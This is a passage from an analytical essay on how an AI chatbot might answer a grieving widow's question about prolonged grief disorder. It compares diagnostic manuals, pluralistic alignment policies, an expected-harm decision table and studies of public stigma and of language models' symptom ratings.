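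The wider public's opinion depends on how grief is described. The Americans in the vignette study by Tse et al. rated a description of persistent, disabling grief as a mental disorder. But in a Finnish survey that the same paper cites, neither laypeople nor psychiatrists called "grief" a disease when shown only the word. A developer could therefore claim public support for either view.

Mourning customs vary even more. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* (Hilberdink, Ghainder and colleagues, 2023) reports that Germans accept a mourning period of one year, some Chinese traditions expect three years after the death of a parent or child, and Balinese families hold rituals for up to ten years. If the widow is German, a clinician might decide that her grief is still within the norm. She would then have no disorder under the ICD-11 either.

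That would probably be a mistake. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* explains that the exception is for people whose culture treats a long period of *acute* grief as normal. A custom of wearing black for a year doesn't mean anyone expects a widow to be unable to work for a year. In Bali, despite the ten years of rituals, none of 301 people who had lost relatives in traffic accidents met the criteria for the disorder. The rituals may protect people, or criteria based mostly on Western patients may miss how Balinese grief goes wrong, which would be Kleinman's category fallacy again.

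### Six policies and their answers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to handle disagreement among people. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model adopts whichever perspective someone asks for. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

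The distributional kind is useful for simulating a survey but would be a poor way to answer the widow. If 60% of clinicians would diagnose her, the model would answer yes six times in ten, and she could get the opposite answer by asking again. The policies below include the other two kinds, each with the sort of reply it would produce.

| Policy | Reply to the widow |
|---|---|
| Follow one manual | DSM-5-TR: "No. Prolonged grief disorder requires at least a year." ICD-11: "Quite possibly. A clinician could diagnose prolonged grief disorder now." |
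| Average the frameworks | "Not yet. The limit is nine months, so you may have it in a month's time." |
| Choose by purpose and place | "For an American insurance claim, not yet. At a clinic that uses the ICD-11, quite possibly. For understanding yourself, the date matters less than how you are coping." |
| Present the main views (Overton) | "Experts disagree. The WHO allows this diagnosis after six months and American psychiatrists after 12. Some critics reject it altogether." |
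| Let the user or operator choose (steerable) | "Would you like me to use the international definition or the American one?" |
| Describe symptoms and need for help first | "You have longed for him every day for eight months, and you can hardly work. That is reason enough to get help now. Have you had any thoughts of ending your life? Some clinicians would already call this prolonged grief disorder, and others would wait until a year has passed." |

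A developer who follows one manual also adopts its mistakes. If fear of a backlash set the 12-month limit, a chatbot will repeat that limit to everyone who asks, for as long as it stays in the manual. On the other hand, a published rule is easy to check, and a developer can update the model when the manual changes. I find that persuasive for insurance forms, where the American rule applies. But a grieving person who is told they don't have the disorder could easily conclude that they don't need help, which the DSM-5-TR doesn't imply.

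Averaging is the weakest option. The average of six and 12 months is nine, a limit that no manual uses and that a clinician in either system would have to ignore. Averaging can cancel random errors in people's ratings, but the two limits are decisions, so averaging them only produces a third limit.

Choosing by purpose seems much more sensible. In *ICD-11 Prolonged Grief Disorder Criteria*, Eisma, Rosner and Comtesse (2020) propose a version of this for researchers, who would run the same analysis under several readings of the ICD-11's loose criteria. One objection is that a chatbot usually doesn't know why someone is asking. Another is that two equally distressed people will get different answers. The second isn't very serious if each answer states its purpose, because a question about insurance and a question about oneself are different questions. The first is harder to deal with. The reply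 in the table covers three purposes, but the widow probably has only one.

A model that presents the main views risks false balance. Both official bodies accept the diagnosis, so giving the critics equal space would misrepresent expert opinion. Presenting the views also burdens someone in distress with a dispute she didn't ask about. A developer can reduce both problems by having the model keep the disagreement to a sentence or two and give each view space in proportion to its support.

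OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that broadly support this approach. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to describe significant views on contested topics fairly and to give each view attention in proportion to its factual support. On medical matters, models should inform users without taking the place of a professional. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution calls for balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or ambiguous evidence, and for plain statements where the evidence is clear. It warns against false balance and accepts that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. A model that followed it could tell the widow that the 12-month limit may partly reflect concerns about public relations. Neither document settles which manual should come first, so developers still have to decide.

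Letting someone else choose the definition works well when that person is a professional. A psychotherapist in Leipzig and one in Boston each know which definition they need. Asking the widow, who doesn't know, to pick one amounts to asking her to diagnose herself. Operators, the businesses that build products on a model, have their own interests. A company that sells grief therapy gains from the six-month limit, and an insurer gains from the 12-month one. A developer could reply that the choice should affect only the label. Under either definition, the model would still ask about suicide and recommend help to someone who can't function.

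The symptoms-first reply answers her yes-or-no question, but only at the end, so it may look like a dodge. It starts with the part of the answer that doesn't depend on whether eight months is long enough. It also sends her towards treatment before anyone has established that she is ill, and critics of the diagnosis would say this still medicalises grief. In *Beliefs About Causes and Cures of Prolonged Grief Disorder*, a Syrian refugee predicts that someone in her country who was sent to a psychologist would respond, "I am only grieving". A good reply might therefore mention a friend, a bereavement group or a religious leader as well as a therapist.

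### Public aims and expert rules

So far, the developer has been choosing alone. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) propose that the public decide what a chatbot's replies should achieve and that experts write the rules for achieving it. Someone who prefers one reply to another may only be guessing, perhaps wrongly, that it will help. Asking people about aims instead keeps such guesses out of the result.

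They tried this for three kinds of conversation about mental health. For each kind, about 300 Americans suggested outcomes that a chatbot should bring about or avoid, and values it should respect. GPT-4 drafted aims from the statements that had support in every demographic group, seven mental health experts revised the drafts, and another 300 or so people voted on them. The final sets received 96% to 98% support overall, and at least 92% in every group. An earlier process, in which the public voted on a policy for the model's behaviour, reached 76%. The participants were keener on AI than most Americans, which may have raised support slightly.

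The experts then wrote between nine and 27 rules for each kind of conversation. The researchers scored each rule against each aim by taking the share of experts who thought it would help and subtracting the share who thought it would hurt. If five of seven expected a rule to help and one expected it to hurt, it would score $(5-1)/7\approx0.57$. Let $\phi_r$ be a rule's average score across the aims, and let $a_r$ be how well a reply follows the rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), as judged by a language model. The reply's overall score is

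$$\frac{\sum_r a_r\,\phi_r}{\sum_r \phi_r}.$$

On 65 replies, these scores correlated at 0.841 with experts' ratings of how well each reply served the aims. Weighting every rule equally gave almost the same correlation (0.833). The rules experts initially liked best tended to be slightly less useful for predicting those ratings.

The widow may fit two of the three kinds of conversation, and the rules for them differ. Under the DSM-5-TR, she may belong with people whose symptoms fall short of a formal diagnosis, but her troubles at work put her with people who can barely function. Someone has to decide which group she belongs in before any of the rules can apply.

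The aims also leave the original dispute unresolved. One aim is to prevent users from forming "a clinically inaccurate perception of mental health". Nearly everyone can support that, including people who disagree about which answers are inaccurate. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree on aims more easily than on policies. They are probably right, but part of the reason is that broad aims postpone the disagreement.

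Still, the division of labour is a good idea, and it suits a question that Konya and colleagues didn't ask. The public could judge how bad it is to tell a grieving person that she is ill when she isn't, compared with missing an illness she has, and experts could estimate how likely each mistake is.

### A decision table

A developer can combine these two ingredients by giving each framework a weight and each mistake a score for how bad it is. All the numbers in the next two tables are invented. The first table shows three ways to weight four frameworks.

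| Framework | Disorder at eight months? | Equal weights | ICD-11 clinic | American insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-11 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| DSM-5-TR | No | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Severity scale, score above 30 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One-year mourning custom | No | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total weight for yes ($w$) | | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The "yes" for the severity scale is generous, since a high score only calls for further evaluation.

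Suppose that a wrong "no" does 10 units of harm, because the widow may put off treatment that works. In clinical trials, a 16-session therapy for prolonged grief outperformed antidepressants and other treatments for depression, according to the New York Times article. Suppose that a wrong "yes" does 4 units, because she may come to distrust ordinary feelings. The symptoms-first reply is less definite, so let it do 2 units of harm if "yes" was right and 1 if "no" was right. The expected harms are

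$$H_{\text{yes}}=4(1-w),\qquad H_{\text{no}}=10w,\qquad H_{\text{symptoms}}=2w+(1-w)=1+w.$$

| Reply | Equal weights | ICD-11 clinic | American insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2.0 | **0.8** | 3.8 |
| "No" | 5.0 | 8.0 | **0.5** |
| Symptoms first | **1.5** | 1.8 | 1.05 |

Each reply is best under one of the three weightings. With these harms, a plain "no" is best when $w$ is below about 0.11, a plain "yes" is best when it is above 0.6, and describing symptoms first is best in between.

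The choice of policy depends on the harm scores as much as on the weights. If users found the symptoms-first reply evasive and both of its harms rose by one unit, its expected harm under equal weights would be 2.5, and a plain "yes" would have a lower expected harm. The table can't show that any policy is correct, but to fill it in, a developer has to state how much worse one mistake is than another, which a score for agreement with a manual leaves out.

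Researchers can measure some of these harms, including the stigma that critics fear the diagnosis brings. In *Public stigma towards prolonged grief disorder*, Gonschor, Eisma and colleagues (2020) had 852 German speakers read about a widow or widower two years after the death. Some read about severe grief with a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder, some about the same grief without a diagnosis, and some about a person who had adapted well. On a scale from 7 to 28, participants' wish to keep their distance averaged about 14.7 with the diagnosis, 14.4 without it, and 10.3 for the person who had adapted. Other people seem to react to the grief and hardly at all to the diagnosis.

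This is a reason to lower the estimated harm of a wrong "yes", but not by much. Only 29% of the participants had heard of prolonged grief disorder, and a better-known label might have a larger effect. The experiment also measured only what strangers think of Ruth, so it doesn't show what she would think of herself.

### Tools or rival hypotheses?

The expected-harm formula treats $w$ as the probability that the widow has a disorder. A serious objection is that the ICD-11 and the DSM-5-TR are tools that committees made for somewhat different jobs, not rival hypotheses, one of which will turn out to be true. Similarly, countries set different voting ages, and it would be silly to say that 18 has a 70% probability of being the true one.

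A developer could answer that the weights are shares of users. If 80% of the people who ask live where clinics use the ICD-11, the expected harm is an average over all users. That makes sense of the arithmetic, but asking the widow where she lives is usually better than guessing from those shares.

A more promising answer is to assign the probability to a future outcome rather than to a manual. Let $q$ be the chance that, without help, she will still be unable to function a year from now. A "no" is then a mistake if she would have stayed ill, and a "yes" is a mistake if she would have recovered. The formulas stay the same with $q$ in place of $w$, and researchers could estimate $q$ from follow-up studies of bereaved people. They would still have to decide what counts as recovery, so the choice of framework would still have some effect.

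Whether the objection succeeds also depends on what a disorder is. Jerome Wakefield, a professor of social work, holds that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction, meaning that a psychological mechanism has failed to do what it evolved to do and that the failure harms the person. On this broadly realist view, there is a fact about whether the widow's capacity to grieve has broken down or is only working slowly. The manuals are then evidence about that fact, and it makes sense to speak of the probability that she has a disorder.

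Nobody knows how to measure dysfunction. Prigerson and Maciejewski have argued that prolonged grief is pathological because it involves distress and impairment and predicts later depression and suicidal thoughts. Aftab replies in Psychiatry at the Margins that none of this identifies a dysfunction, except in the DSM's everyday sense of something not working as people expect. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* shows that an older edition, the DSM-III-R, excluded merely "expectable" responses to a death. That rule doesn't help much either, because people disagree about what to expect at eight months.

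Peter Zachar, one of the three historians of the diagnosis, describes psychiatric categories as practical kinds, which people choose for their purposes and can choose well or badly in the light of evidence. On this view, there would be no fact about which time limit is true beyond how well each one serves a purpose. A six-month limit could be right for a clinic that wants to treat people early, and a 12-month limit could be right for a study that wants to exclude anyone who might recover without treatment.

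Critics of this view worry that it would justify any category that enough people found convenient. Psychiatrists once listed homosexuality as a disorder. Warren Kinghorn writes in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* that the DSM first defined "mental disorder" in response to the controversy over that listing, and that people have widely ignored the definitions since. A pragmatist can answer that the listing greatly harmed the people it covered, so it failed by practical standards too. This seems right to me, provided the people with the diagnosis have a say in what counts as harm.

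A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute before replying to the widow. If Wakefield is right, nobody can yet be sure whether she has a disorder, and if Zachar is right, the answer depends on what she wants it for. Neither view gives the model a reason to tell her that she will become ill on the first anniversary of her husband's death.

### Testing the symptoms-first reply

The symptoms-first policy depends on models recognising symptoms reasonably well. Lenz and colleagues tested this with three simulated psychiatric interviews, in which the same actor played a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. Ten models read the transcripts and marked each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable. A panel of three senior psychiatrists supplied the correct answers, and 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, rated videos of the same interviews.

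The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, got 72% of the ratings right. The clinicians averaged 68%, with individual scores ranging from 36% to 89%. Lenz and colleagues chose the best models after seeing the results, which somewhat overstates their accuracy, and the ten models averaged only 61%. Giving the models the official definitions of the symptoms didn't reliably help; without them, the average was 63%.

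For the widow, the kinds of mistake matter more than the totals. When the clinicians' most common rating for an absent symptom was wrong, it was usually "present" (14 of 17 errors). GPT-5.1 mostly erred by rating absent symptoms "not assessable" (28 of 37). This was partly because it couldn't see the patient, and it marked 63% of the ratings that depend on observation, such as restlessness, as not assessable. But it was also more cautious about symptoms that a transcript can reveal. A chatbot this cautious would be less likely to find symptoms that the widow doesn't have. It would also need to ask her about the symptoms it couldn't assess, which the models in the experiment had no opportunity to do.

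The study only partly supports the policy. None of the interviews was about grief, and trained psychiatrists had asked the questions, whereas a chatbot gets a few sentences and has to ask its own. The main ratings did not account for severity, and nobody rated how urgently the patient needed help, although a judgment of urgency is half of what the policy is meant to provide. Any two clinicians gave the same symptom rating only 65.4% of the time, so a developer who moves from labels to symptoms still faces disagreement among experts.

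Researchers could test the policy on grief without much extra work. The same actor could play the widow in two interviews, with identical symptoms, first eight months after the death and then 14 months after it. A model that follows the policy should describe her symptoms the same way and recommend help with the same urgency both times, changing only its sentence about the DSM-5-TR.
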